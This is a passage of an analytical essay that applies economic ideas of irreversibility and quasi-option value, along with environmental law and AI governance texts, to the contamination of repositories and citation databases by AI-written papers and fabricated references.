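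Economists have had the same argument about climate change, because money spent on cutting emissions is itself a sunk cost. Fisher, whom Sunstein quotes, concluded that theory alone cannot determine whether uncertainty calls for controlling emissions sooner or later. Sunstein thinks the likely losses from warming are large enough to justify the irreversible spending, but he reaches that conclusion by weighing the losses against the spending.

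Knowledge stores can often avoid both losses. The repository could accept unscreened papers into a separate, clearly labelled collection and keep them out of its main search results until somebody has checked them. It would lose fewer papers than if it refused them, and it could remove a bad batch fairly easily. The Guardian has a similar arrangement with the Internet Archive, in which the crawler saves the articles but the public can't see them. A labelled collection still costs money to run, and users may ignore the label, so this works better for some stores than for others.

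### What people can learn by waiting

The OECD chapter is blunt about delay without learning: if nobody can resolve the ignorance, there is nothing to gain. Suppose the staff have only a probability *q* of finding out next period which outcome to expect. Waiting is then worth

1.2 + 4.8*q*,

which beats the 3.2 from opening now only if *q* is above about 42 percent. People who use the argument to justify a delay should therefore be able to name what they expect to learn and roughly when.

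Some questions about contamination look answerable within a few years, such as how often authors copy fabricated references or how many sound papers a screening tool rejects. Others get harder to answer with time, such as which of last year's web pages people wrote without AI help. For those questions, a delay in setting up provenance records is itself irreversible.

Learning may also depend on what people do. Fisher and Hanemann assume that it doesn't, but they explain in a footnote to the 1986 paper how it would affect the case for controlling pollution. The case is weaker if people can find out the consequences of pollution only by continuing to pollute, and stronger if they can find out what control does only by trying it.

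A small trial can supply the information at less risk. Suppose that the staff will learn nothing unless they open, but a trial with a tenth of the uploads would tell them everything. If gains and damage shrink in proportion, the trial brings in 0.2 now, leads to a gain of 10 in the good case and costs 1.2 in the bad one. It is worth

0.2 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 5.72,

compared with 3.2 for opening fully and 1.2 for waiting in ignorance. The assumption about proportions could fail, though. If a few fabricated papers are enough to get copied into other databases, a tenth of the uploads might do much more than a tenth of the damage.

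### Learning does not always favour caution

In the repository example, the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting. But Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had relied on special cases. He worked out conditions under which the prospect of better information makes people more cautious now (the "irreversibility effect") and others under which it makes them less cautious.

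Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither set of conditions. They also added uncertainty and learning to a more realistic model. Contrary to the usual view, they found that for most of the values they tried, governments should cut emissions less now if they expect better information later than if they don't.

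This can happen because emissions add to a stock without taking away anyone's later choices. Logging a forest rules out preserving it, but a country that emits a lot this year can still cut sharply next year. The irreversibility matters only if people might later want to take gas out of the air and can't. If they expect never to want that, learning can make it reasonable to put off costly cuts until they know how large the cuts need to be.

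Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, showed when learning should lead to caution in a problem of this kind. In their model, people consume something now that may turn out to be toxic, and the later damage is proportional to how much has built up. Better research has two opposing effects. People expect to adapt to whatever they learn, which makes them better off on average and so more willing to consume now. But their later exposure will vary more with the findings, which gives them a reason to consume less now in case the findings are bad.

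If people can always reverse what they have consumed, the second effect outweighs the first only when their prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly a riskier future leads them to save more. In one standard family of preferences, with wealth *x*, risk aversion is γ/*x* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*x*. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so they don't settle whether the condition holds.

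Adding irreversibility pushes towards caution in their model, but other effects can outweigh it. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, going from no information to the best research they considered cut present consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if people could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. With γ = 2, better information increased consumption when there was no limit on removal, but could increase or reduce it when there was.

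The case for acting now also depends on when the irreversible damage would begin. Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper calls a period critical if failing to act in it means that acting later could never be worthwhile, whatever people learn. In a critical period, the prospect of learning always strengthens the case for acting. If the damage begins only after a delay, people may learn enough to act in the meantime, so the prospect of learning could strengthen or weaken the case for acting now. Fisher and Hanemann suspected that it would usually still strengthen the case, but they left that to case studies. In *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher later replied to the sceptics that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, including in some problems where today's benefits depend on earlier choices.

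Contaminated stores include both kinds of problem. A journal that lets through a few extra fabricated references this year can still start checking next year, so it is more like a country emitting greenhouse gases. The case for an irreversibility premium is weaker there, and the expected damage is probably the journal's better reason for checking. A web archive that saves pages without recording when it collected them is more like the loggers, because no later policy can supply the dates. The journal could become more like the loggers if fabricated references began to be copied faster than they were removed, making the contamination self-sustaining.

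### One contributor among many

An individual author might say that none of this applies to a single paper. Suppose 1,000 authors each consider uploading one unchecked paper, and together they would do damage of 12 in the bad case. One paper's average share is 0.012, so the store will end up in much the same condition whether or not that author uploads theirs.

Each author's small share of the expected damage remains even if damage occurs only when uploads pass some threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, each author has a one in 1,000 chance of providing the upload that crosses it. Multiplied by 12, that chance gives an expected loss of 0.012, as before. Most of this loss falls on other people, though, so authors who consider only their own interests will upload anyway.

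The objection is stronger against the premium than against the expected damage. An author who waits a year to see what happens does not preserve the option of an uncontaminated store if the other 999 upload. Similarly, if all the other repositories open and fabricated papers spread through shared databases, a repository that waited gives up its gain of 2 and may still suffer much of the damage.

So quasi-option value is mainly a reason for those who can decide for many contributors at once, such as the staff of a large repository or a group of publishers acting together. Feinberg's account of accumulative harm also relies on limits that bind everyone. The argument also depends on how far contamination has already gone. Fisher and Hanemann note that if a polluted lake is past recovery, there may be no reason left to control pollution. An editor who believes a store is already beyond restoring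 can't appeal to the value of keeping it restorable, but may still have good reason to stop the harm from growing.

### Counting the premium twice

The value of 6 for waiting already includes the benefit of learning. Someone who then adds a quasi-option value of 4.8 "for irreversibility" counts that benefit twice and gets 10.8. This can lead to the wrong decision. If opening now brought 5 this period instead of 2, it would be worth 6.2 in total, slightly more than waiting. Adding the extra 4.8 would make waiting seem far better.

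Adding 4.8 is correct only if the starting figure is 1.2, which ignores learning. The OECD chapter quotes a textbook by Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who call quasi-option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". They mean that it isn't another good the forest provides, like timber and recreation. Someone who has already worked through the choices in sequence doesn't need to calculate quasi-option value.

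Few editors or archivists will draw up a decision tree, so an explicit premium can be a useful correction to a simpler estimate. But there is little evidence on how large it should be. One study of forests in Costa Rica found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa measured the equivalent value as how much less they would pay to commit at once than if they could first take a year to learn more. This difference was more than 75 percent of what they would pay on average. Such examples are scarce, according to the OECD chapter that reports both results, and neither result concerns a knowledge store.

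### Discounting and losses to later generations

All these figures give next period's gains and losses the same weight as today's. Economists usually discount future gains and losses by multiplying them by a factor β less than 1. For the original repository, with damage that nobody can clean up, opening now is then worth 2 + 1.2β and waiting is worth 6β, so waiting is better only if β is above about 0.42. β falls to that level after about 30 years at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and after about 13 years at 7 percent. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is not worthwhile if the answer takes longer than that to arrive.

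The threshold depends on the case. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and later brings either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing now is worth 1 on average. Waiting lets the investor avoid the project if it would bring nothing, and is worth 1.5β on average, so the investor should wait only if β is above two thirds.

The discount rate also affects the present value of the damage. A loss of 1 a year forever has a present value of 1 divided by the discount rate, or about 14 at 7 percent, 33 at 3 percent and 100 at 1 percent. If the repository's bad outcome meant a loss of 33 instead of 12, opening now would be worth about −5.3, and the staff would reject it even if they ignored the possibility of learning more. At a low discount rate, an ordinary calculation may already rule out the irreversible choice, and a premium would not change the decision. But a low rate also raises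 the present value of lasting benefits, so it favours caution only if the damage outlasts the benefits.

Restoration costs can rise while people wait. Fisher and Hanemann mention that early control becomes more attractive if the delay in an ecosystem's recovery grows faster than the discount rate. Much the same is true of cleaning up records. Suppose a clean-up would cost 4 today, and the cost rises by 5 percent a year as bad records spread to other databases. In 20 years it would cost about 10.6, which is 5.9 in today's terms at a 3 percent discount rate. Waiting therefore makes the work more expensive even after discounting.

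At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a loss of 100 to readers in 2126 counts as about 5 today. A common defence of discounting is that later generations will probably be richer, so a given loss will matter less to them. This is reasonable for things money can buy, and it may hold for a citation database that later users could pay to rebuild. It is much weaker for a lost record of who wrote what, because no amount of wealth will recover it. If the loss is also incommensurable, the figure of 100 leaves something out even before discounting. Many philosophers also reject discounting a loss simply because it comes later, though they may accept discounting for other reasons, such as the chance that nobody will be around to suffer the loss.

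People today also don't know what later generations will care about, which Fisher and Hanemann treat as one of the things society may learn. If people protect a lake that their descendants turn out not to value, the descendants can resume polluting it, but if people ruin a lake that their descendants would have valued, the descendants can't restore it. Similarly, historians in 2100 can throw away a dated copy of the web if they find it useless, but they can't make one if nobody kept it. They also won't be able to recover pages that a cautious archive declined to save.

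## How do environmental law and AI rules treat irreversible harm?

Officials who decide whether to allow a dam or a railway follow rules and rarely calculate quasi-option value. Many environmental rules explicitly mention irreversible damage. Most of these specify when to examine the damage, who has to justify a decision and what to do when the evidence is incomplete, but few forbid the damage outright.

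### Uncertainty as an excuse for delay

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement of principles. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The UN climate convention, which opened for signature at the same summit, contains nearly the same sentence, with "should not" in place of the declaration's "shall not". Sunstein notes that San Francisco has a similar rule, which also covers damage to people's health.

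Under the principle, a government can't put off a measure merely because scientists are unsure, but it can still refuse because the measure costs too much or the damage would be small. The principle applies to "serious or irreversible" damage, so it literally covers damage that is irreversible but trivial. The requirement that measures be cost-effective presumably filters out most such cases.

### Disclosure before a decision

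Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve a project that would significantly affect the environment. For most of the act's history, each statement had to list "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the project would involve.

The US Forest Service's handbook distinguishes irreversible commitments from irretrievable ones. An irreversible commitment uses up something that nature replaces very slowly or never, such as a mineral deposit. An irretrievable commitment gives up production for a period of time. If a ski resort occupies a forest for thirty years, the trees can grow back afterwards, but the timber that would have grown there in the meantime is lost. Sunstein's example of a lost afternoon of tennis is irretrievable in this sense.

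The list helps only if officials see it before they decide. Sunstein notes that courts have insisted that agencies consider environmental effects before making irretrievable commitments. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), which he cites, federal officials signed an agreement to support the Makah tribe's plan to hunt grey whales before assessing the effects. The appeals court ruled that the assessment came too late and ordered a new one.

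The Endangered Species Act goes further. While an agency consults wildlife officials about a project that may harm a protected species, neither the agency nor the applicant may make irreversible commitments that would rule out less harmful alternatives. This prohibition ends once the agency has met the act's consultation requirements.

### The 2023 amendments and the Seven County decision

Congress narrowed NEPA in 2023. According to Parsons Behle's *Debt Ceiling Legislation Includes Significant Amendments to National Environmental Policy Act*, a law firm's summary, environmental impact statements now have to list only irreversible commitments of "Federal resources". If a federally approved railway destroys a wetland on private land, officials may no longer have to list the loss under this heading, though they must still describe the project's reasonably foreseeable effects elsewhere in the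 statement. The act now also explicitly requires them to analyse any environmental harm that would come from not going ahead with the project.

The Supreme Court further limited NEPA in May 2025, in a case about a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The agency in charge had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the railway. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the agency had not fully studied the additional oil drilling and refining the railway might lead to. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, although three justices joined a separate opinion.

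Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) describes the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". An agency that has described a project's environmental harms may decide that the benefits outweigh them. Courts must defer to the agency's reasonable choices about what to study and in how much detail, and the agency need not study the effects of separate projects. Kavanaugh complains that courts have turned a modest requirement into a way to block construction, including wind farms and other clean-energy projects.

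He adds that a flawed statement does not necessarily void the approval, at least without reason to believe that a fuller one might have led the agency to reject the project. If officials leave an irreversible loss out of a statement, a court may now let construction continue, and the loss may happen before anyone corrects the statement.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the decision is new. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standards, modified them or announced new ones. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* points out that the Supreme Court had never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge. Challengers had won in lower courts, though, so the decision will probably have most of its effect there.

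### When courts order a halt

A preliminary injunction halts a project while a court considers the case. Sunstein thinks a special precautionary principle underlies federal courts' decisions on whether to grant one when there is a risk of irreparable environmental harm. One of his examples is *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), in which opponents of a cargo port on Sears Island, Maine, argued that officials had not properly assessed its effects.

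Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, reasoned that going ahead with a project without a proper assessment causes a separate harm. Agencies and investors become committed to a project as they spend money on it, so a better assessment done later is less likely to change their minds. The appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider the injunction with this harm in mind.

Challengers seeking an injunction must show irreparable harm, and also that they will probably win the case, that halting the project would do less harm than letting it continue, and that a halt would serve the public interest. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible. The Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's sonar training off California because the need for realistic training outweighed the harm to whales and other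 marine mammals, even if that harm was irreparable.

Lawyers call a harm irreparable when money cannot make up for it, which is not quite the same as irreversible. If a fire destroys a warehouse of wheat, the loss is irreversible, but the owner can use the damages to buy more wheat.

### Protecting a resource unless the cost is unacceptable

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a firmer rule in *Resource Conservation* (1952). He observed that renewable resources such as fisheries have a critical zone, in which reversing their decline becomes uneconomic. His safe minimum standard is to keep the resource out of that zone. In 1978 Richard Bishop applied the idea to endangered species, proposing that society prevent extinctions unless the cost of doing so is unacceptably large.

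Suppose that saving a species of fish would cost $10 million, and economists' best estimate of the benefits is $6 million. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would favour letting the species die out. Under the safe minimum standard, officials save it unless the cost to society is unacceptable. Opponents of protection therefore have to show that the cost is unacceptable, which is much harder than showing that it exceeds an uncertain estimate of the benefits. But nobody has defined "unacceptable", so two officials could apply the standard in good faith and reach opposite decisions.

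In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the US Supreme Court enforced a strict ban in the Endangered Species Act and stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, because it would destroy the only known habitat of a fish called the snail darter. Congress responded by creating a committee that can exempt projects from the Act. The committee refused to exempt Tellico, but Congress then passed a special exemption, and engineers completed the dam in 1979. Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and the government took the fish off the list of threatened species in 2022, so the irreversible loss that the ban was meant to prevent did not happen.

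### The International Court of Justice on climate change

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Such opinions are not binding, but they are influential statements of what the law already requires. The Court quotes Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and treats precaution as a guide to interpreting states' obligations, not as a separate obligation under the climate treaties.

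In environmental law, the main duty of states is to prevent significant harm to the environment. They fulfil it through due diligence, which means taking the measures reasonably available to them, so the occurrence of harm alone doesn't breach the duty. The more probable and serious the possible harm, the more they have to do. Irreversibility can make a harm more serious, but it is not a separate factor in this test. A state that ignores plausible signs of risk because the science is unsettled fails to show due diligence.

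The Court also said that the duty can arise from the cumulative effect of many acts, even if each is insignificant alone and one state's share is hard to work out. This differs from Feinberg's view that a small contribution is wrongful only if it breaks an authoritative scheme of limits. However, the Court concluded that states can avert the climate risk only by cooperating, so it didn't solve the problem of the lone contributor.

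Irreversibility most clearly affects remedies. A state that breaks international law must normally restore the situation that would have existed without the breach. The Court observed that this may be difficult or unfeasible for environmental harm, which is often "not easily reversible". If restoration is impossible, the state owes compensation for damage that can be assessed in money. If one accepts Sunstein's idea of incommensurable loss, such a payment leaves part of the loss uncompensated.

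### Why so few outright bans?

Nearly every large project permanently uses something up, so a law against irreversible acts would prohibit mining and most construction. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) says that activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature "shall be avoided", but the charter is not binding, and governments kept approving mines. The Montreal Protocol does impose a ban, requiring states to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals on a fixed schedule, but those chemicals threatened very large and well-measured damage, and industry could develop substitutes.

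Most of the rules instead use irreversibility to decide when officials must pause and deliberate, and how strong a case someone needs to proceed. Irreversibility can either add procedural requirements or remove them. Sunstein cites American laws on oil spills and hazardous waste that normally require a plan before anyone spends certain public money on restoring natural resources. Officials can skip the plan when they must act to avoid an irreversible loss.

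Some versions of precaution are much stronger. The World Charter also said that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that such a principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, including doing nothing. People who think it favours one option are usually overlooking the risks of the other. For example, a new drug may have unknown side effects, but patients may die if regulators hold it back. A repository deciding whether to accept unscreened papers also risks losses either way.

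Sunstein proposes a narrower alternative, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, officials should be willing to accept an extra burden, financial or otherwise, to avoid irreversible harm. This burden is called an irreversibility premium. Sunstein summarizes the attitude as "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". This suits climate change, where the precaution is to cut emissions, but for a repository the precaution is often to wait.

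This version avoids the paralysis because it limits how much officials must pay to prevent irreversible harm. If both options carry irreversible losses, an absolute rule would forbid both, but this version lets officials compare the cost of guarding against each. Sunstein admits that the principle is vague, though, and it doesn't settle how much officials should pay.

### What the AI texts cover

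Several texts that govern AI companies or their models also mention reversibility, but none of those discussed here treats the condition of a shared knowledge store as worth protecting in itself.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Recital 79 says that when companies judge how significant a risk is, they could consider, besides its probability and severity, how many people it may affect, whether it may be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The last of these is very close to restoration cost. But a recital only helps courts interpret the binding articles, and this one says only that companies "could" consider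 these factors.

The European Commission has designated Wikipedia as a very large platform, so the act applies to at least one important store. The risks the act lists are mostly to people and public life, such as damage to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Invented medical advice on Wikipedia might well qualify, but a fabricated reference in an article about medieval pottery almost certainly would not.

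The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Under that chapter, harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse can help make a risk systemic. Such harm includes lasting changes that would take extraordinary effort to repair. Invented references scattered over thousands of journals fit this description quite well. However, the AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can fabricate references. The four risks that developers must always assess are chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

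The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) apply to all companies. Under them, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and whether it is irremediable, meaning that nobody can restore the victims to a position equivalent to their previous one. If a company cannot address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irremediable, which is another rule about timing. The Principles would cover patients injured because of a false trial, but would cover the false record only as a cause of harm to people.

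The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's Claude models should think and behave, lists irreversibility among the things Claude should weigh when judging how severe a harm would be. Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions when it works with little supervision, because the moment before such an action is usually the best time to ask a person. Anthropic justifies the constitution's short list of absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, partly by how severe or irreversible the harms would be. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people reason well and to play a good role in how society forms its beliefs. This is related to contamination, but the constitution has no specific guidance on what a model should add to a database.

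OpenAI's Model Spec serves the same purpose for OpenAI's models. Under its 2025 versions, a model that was acting for a user and was unsure what the user wanted was supposed to be cautious and keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. This protects someone whose assistant might delete the wrong folder, but it does little to protect a citation database from a user who clearly asks for a thousand invented articles, because the model has not misunderstood the request. Other parts of the Spec, on honesty or harm to third parties, might still give the model a reason to refuse.

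### A plan to upload a million articles

Suppose a company wants to upload a million AI-written articles to an open repository like Zenodo, each with its own DOI. The articles summarize what is known about obscure chemicals, and many would be useful. Each has 20 references. If 1 percent of the references are fabricated, the upload would add 200,000 fabricated references, more than Zhao and colleagues estimated for all four of their collections in 2025.

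Under Principle 15, the repository's staff could not delay cheap safeguards merely because nobody knows how far the bad records would spread. If they followed NEPA, they would have to write down what they could not undo and consider alternatives. They could not recall copies that other databases or AI developers had already downloaded. Even after deleting a file, they would normally keep a page saying that it once existed, because a DOI is meant to be permanent.

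| Form of the upload | What other databases would probably take in | What the staff must do to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A million separate records | Up to a million new works | Remove every record and ask each database that copied them to do the same |
| A labelled collection, left out of the repository's data feeds | Few records, unless crawlers find the pages | Remove the collection |
| One compressed file with one DOI | A single record, described as a set of AI-written articles | Remove one file |
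| A trial of 1,000 separate records | Up to 1,000 new works | Remove 1,000 records and ask for the removal of any copies |

The single file is by far the easiest to undo, but readers could not find an article by searching for its title. The staff would also have to count what chemists would lose if the company gave up, as NEPA now requires for the option of doing nothing.

The Seven County decision raises the question of how far the staff should trace the effects. Kavanaugh accepts that run-off into a river can count as an effect of a project even if it does damage many miles away, but he excludes the effects of separate projects. If another database automatically copies new Zenodo records every night, that looks like run-off, while an AI company's later decision to train a model on the articles looks more like a separate project. The distinction seems unhelpful for a knowledge store, since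 most of the lasting damage may come from what other people do with the records, and the staff are free to consider both kinds of effect.

*Metcalf v. Daley* suggests doing all this before the repository registers the first DOI. A daily limit would also help by giving the staff time to stop the upload if the early articles turned out badly. At 1,000 articles a day, the full upload would take nearly three years.

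The burden of proof would fall on the company. The International Court of Justice expects states to use readily available technology against a risk, and reference checkers are readily available. Russinovich and colleagues paid about four cents a paper, so checking a million articles by machine might cost about $40,000. Following up the results would cost more. If the checker flagged one article in ten and a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years for one person, so the company may prefer the single file.

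The safe minimum standard works better here if it is used to protect the ability to clean up. The staff could insist that every article be labeled as model-written and carry a batch code, so that anyone could find and remove a whole batch together. Because this takes almost no effort, the standard would require it even if the expected harm were small. With these safeguards, the staff could reasonably accept the single file or the trial immediately, and refuse the million separate records until the company had checked them.

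### Where the comparison with environmental law fails

The railway in Utah needed a federal permit, but no authority issues permits for adding to the world's records. If one repository refuses the articles, the company can try another or put them on its own website. Authors similarly took elsewhere many of the papers that the *International Journal of Cancer* had rejected over misidentified cells. Repositories can set their own rules, and arXiv bans authors who submit unchecked AI output, but these rules don't apply outside the repository that sets them.

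It is also unclear who could go to court. Opponents of the port on Sears Island could argue that officials had broken NEPA, but readers who want to stop the upload would struggle to name a law that the company had broken. Without one, they cannot show that they will probably win, however irreparable the harm. International law lets states act to protect some shared resources, but nobody has an equivalent right on behalf of a citation database. In the climate opinion published by the United Nations, the Court said that even a state that has suffered no injury may demand that another stop breaking its duty to protect the climate system.

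Courts also treat publishing differently from polluting. American judges are extremely reluctant to forbid publication in advance, because such orders can suppress lawful speech, and most false statements about chemicals are lawful. A factory that wants to discharge waste into a river has no comparable defence. This concern about suppressing speech applies mainly to governments, since a private repository can still refuse material under its own editorial policy.

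The hardest thing to supply is a measured baseline. An environmental impact statement compares a project with the present state of the land or water, but few operators of knowledge stores know how contaminated their stores already are. Take a repository with five million papers and 40 references in each. The *Lancet* audit implies that about 0.013 percent of references are fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27 percent for the same archive. The repository would already hold 26,000 fabricated references at the first rate and 540,000 at the second. An extra 200,000 would make the total nearly nine times as large in the first case, but would raise it by only 37 percent in the second. Before accepting a large upload, staff could save a dated snapshot and check a random sample of its references by hand. This would give them a baseline and take far less work than cleaning up afterwards.

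## Is contamination of shared knowledge a distinct class of harm?

Many countries have separate laws for clean air, clean water and endangered species. None has a comparable law for the world's shared records. Whether these records need one depends partly on whether contaminating them differs in kind from other harms. Nobody seems to have published the full case that it does, but several writers have supplied parts of it:

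1. People use a shared knowledge store to check other claims.
2. Bad records that users cannot tell from good ones make the store less useful for checking.
3. People need the store itself to find the bad records.
4. No clean baseline covers what people recorded after the contamination began.
5. Nobody knows what people will want to use the store for in future.

The conclusion is that the harm exceeds the sum of the individual errors and needs a category of its own.

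### When finding a record proves less

Suppose a librarian checks references against a database, and 5 percent of the references are invented. Before contamination, the database lists 95 percent of real works and only 1 percent of invented ones. Finding a title there multiplies the odds that the work is real by 95, and only about one in 1,800 of the references found is invented. If citation-only entries raise the listed share of invented works to 30 percent, a match multiplies the odds by only about 3, and about one in 61 of the references found is invented. The contamination makes every search less informative, including searches for real works.

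Blake-Turner (2020) argues in *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment* that a fake can do damage even if nobody believes it. On this account, people know something only if they can rule out every relevant alternative, and hearing about an alternative is enough to make it relevant. For example, many Americans knew that in 2016 Colin Kaepernick became the first quarterback to kneel in protest during the national anthem. Two years later, someone falsely posted on social media that Tim Tebow had done so in 2012. Readers who doubted the post might still have been unable to rule it out. Blake-Turner adds that people who trust testimony less because of fakes are worse off even when their distrust is reasonable. An editor who now looks up every odd reference is in much the same position.

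But people can often check a claim independently. Blake-Turner gives the example of a stranger at a bus station who says that Barack Obama was born in Argentina, a claim that most people have plenty of other evidence against. The librarian could likewise look at the journal's website or write to the supposed author. These checks take time, and they help less if the other source contains the same error, as sometimes happens with protein databases.

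One could also reply that a few fakes don't make trust unreasonable. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that deepfakes (realistic fake videos) are much less worrying once people recognise how far recordings depend on social norms. On this view, as Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* explains, a deepfake is evidence that somebody broke the norms for using recording technology, as people have done since the early days of photography, and it doesn't change the kind of knowledge that recordings can give. The same could be true of references. The large audits put the fabricated share at 2 percent or less in every collection, so most references still deserve trust. This reply is convincing at present rates, but it would be less convincing if they kept rising.

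Detection may also improve. Zhao and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about automated reference checkers, though they regard references as one of the easiest cases. References can be checked against an index, but nobody has an equivalent for the factual claims in a policy memo or a doctor's notes. Ma thinks checking will keep lagging behind production, because better models let one person produce many plausible papers at once, while somebody still has to check each one separately.

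That overlooks how much work people can save by sharing the results of a check. If one person establishes that a work doesn't exist and attaches a note to its entry, later readers don't have to repeat the search. Ma's own proposal has a similar aim. Authors would publish each paper with a "blueprint", a diagram linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that reviewers wouldn't have to work out the argument from the prose. Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether it saves reviewers time.

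### Cleaning a store with its own records

The most distinctive part of the case is the idea that contamination damages the tools for repairing it. Zhao and colleagues warn that invented works in citation databases can make the databases less useful for finding other invented works, whereas a forest fire does not usually destroy the maps that firefighters use.

Other harms can also weaken the defenses against them, though. HIV infects the immune cells that would normally help fight it, and corruption in a police force can stop the police from investigating corruption. So this feature does not make contamination of shared knowledge a distinct class of harm.

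People can sometimes clean a contaminated store by using its own records. Steinegger and Salzberg found foreign DNA in GenBank by comparing its records with one another. This worked because the great majority of the records were sound, although contaminated ones also led their program to flag some real mouse DNA as foreign. Evidence from outside the store can help too, as DataCite's registration times did with the backdated papers on Zenodo.

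People therefore need the store to find many of its bad records, but they can usually still use it for that when contamination is low.

### Records without a clean copy

A snapshot from before the contamination cannot cover later events. The best objection is that provenance can protect new records. Publishers could sign and timestamp what they release, and AI companies could watermark their models' output with a subtle statistical pattern that software can detect. In *Epistemic decay*, Tredinnick and Laybats (2025) recommend watermarking but are unsure that it would last. They expect a contest between people trying to make AI text undetectable and people trying to detect it, because sellers of AI text have strong reasons to make it pass for human writing.

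Even a perfect system would protect only records made after it began. If every store adopted one in 2028, the records from late 2022 to 2028 would never have a clean baseline, though that gap would stop growing.

The lack of a baseline also matters less when people can check a record against the thing it describes. An encyclopedia editor who doubts an election result can ask the electoral office. Nobody can check in a similar way whether a person wrote an anonymous web page from 2024.

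### Uses that nobody has thought of

Dolezal and colleagues used web pages saved by the Internet Archive to measure the spread of chatbot text, a use nobody was planning when the Archive began saving pages in 1996. People will presumably find uses for today's records that nobody can list now, so an estimate that covers only the known uses is probably too low.

Forests and museum beetle collections also have uncertain future uses. Fisher and Hanemann's wild relative of corn was valuable partly because breeders might find a use for it. Economists already have a method for such cases, so uncertainty about future uses is a reason to apply that method to knowledge stores rather than to create a new class of harm. An assessor who has already allowed for later learning should not add more for unknown uses of the same information, because that would count the same value twice.

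### Larger than the sum of the errors

The harm can exceed the sum of the individual errors. Suppose a careful reader checks every article against a database, so a false claim misleads the reader only if the database wrongly confirms it. If 1 percent of articles contain a false claim and the database confirms 1 percent of false claims, one article in 10,000 misleads the reader. If both figures rise tenfold, to 10 percent, one article in 100 does, which is a hundredfold increase in harm. Adding up the harm each bad record would do in an otherwise clean system would therefore greatly underestimate the total.

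It does not follow that the harm needs a separate class. Similarly, an extra car can delay hundreds of people at rush hour but nobody on an empty road. Transport planners include this in their estimates without treating traffic jams as a special kind of harm.

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) takes this approach to low-quality information. In its model, AI makes poor content much cheaper to produce, while good content stays expensive. Producers ignore the harm their output does to others, and platforms fail to correct this. The result is an inefficiency that ordinary welfare economics can analyse. The paper proposes an index of information pollution, and policies that governments would adjust as the index rises or falls.

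A category could still be useful even if no one gives the harm extra weight. It might put contamination on a checklist so that assessors don't forget it, or lead governments to design suitable laws and institutions.

The case for suitable institutions is quite strong. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes harm to individuals, to groups and to society as a whole. Individuals may not know that an AI system has harmed them, or may find the harm too small to justify a lawsuit. Both problems are common with contaminated records; few readers, for example, would sue over one invented reference. Smuha points to remedies in European environmental law, including an environmental monitoring agency, as well as rights to information and legal review that don't require proof of personal injury. A public body that regularly audited citation databases would be a reasonable equivalent, and its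 audits would also supply the baseline that most stores lack.

### Who holds each position

The literature at least partly supports three positions: that contamination is a separate class of harm, that it should get more weight within ordinary assessment, and that it needs only accurate estimates.

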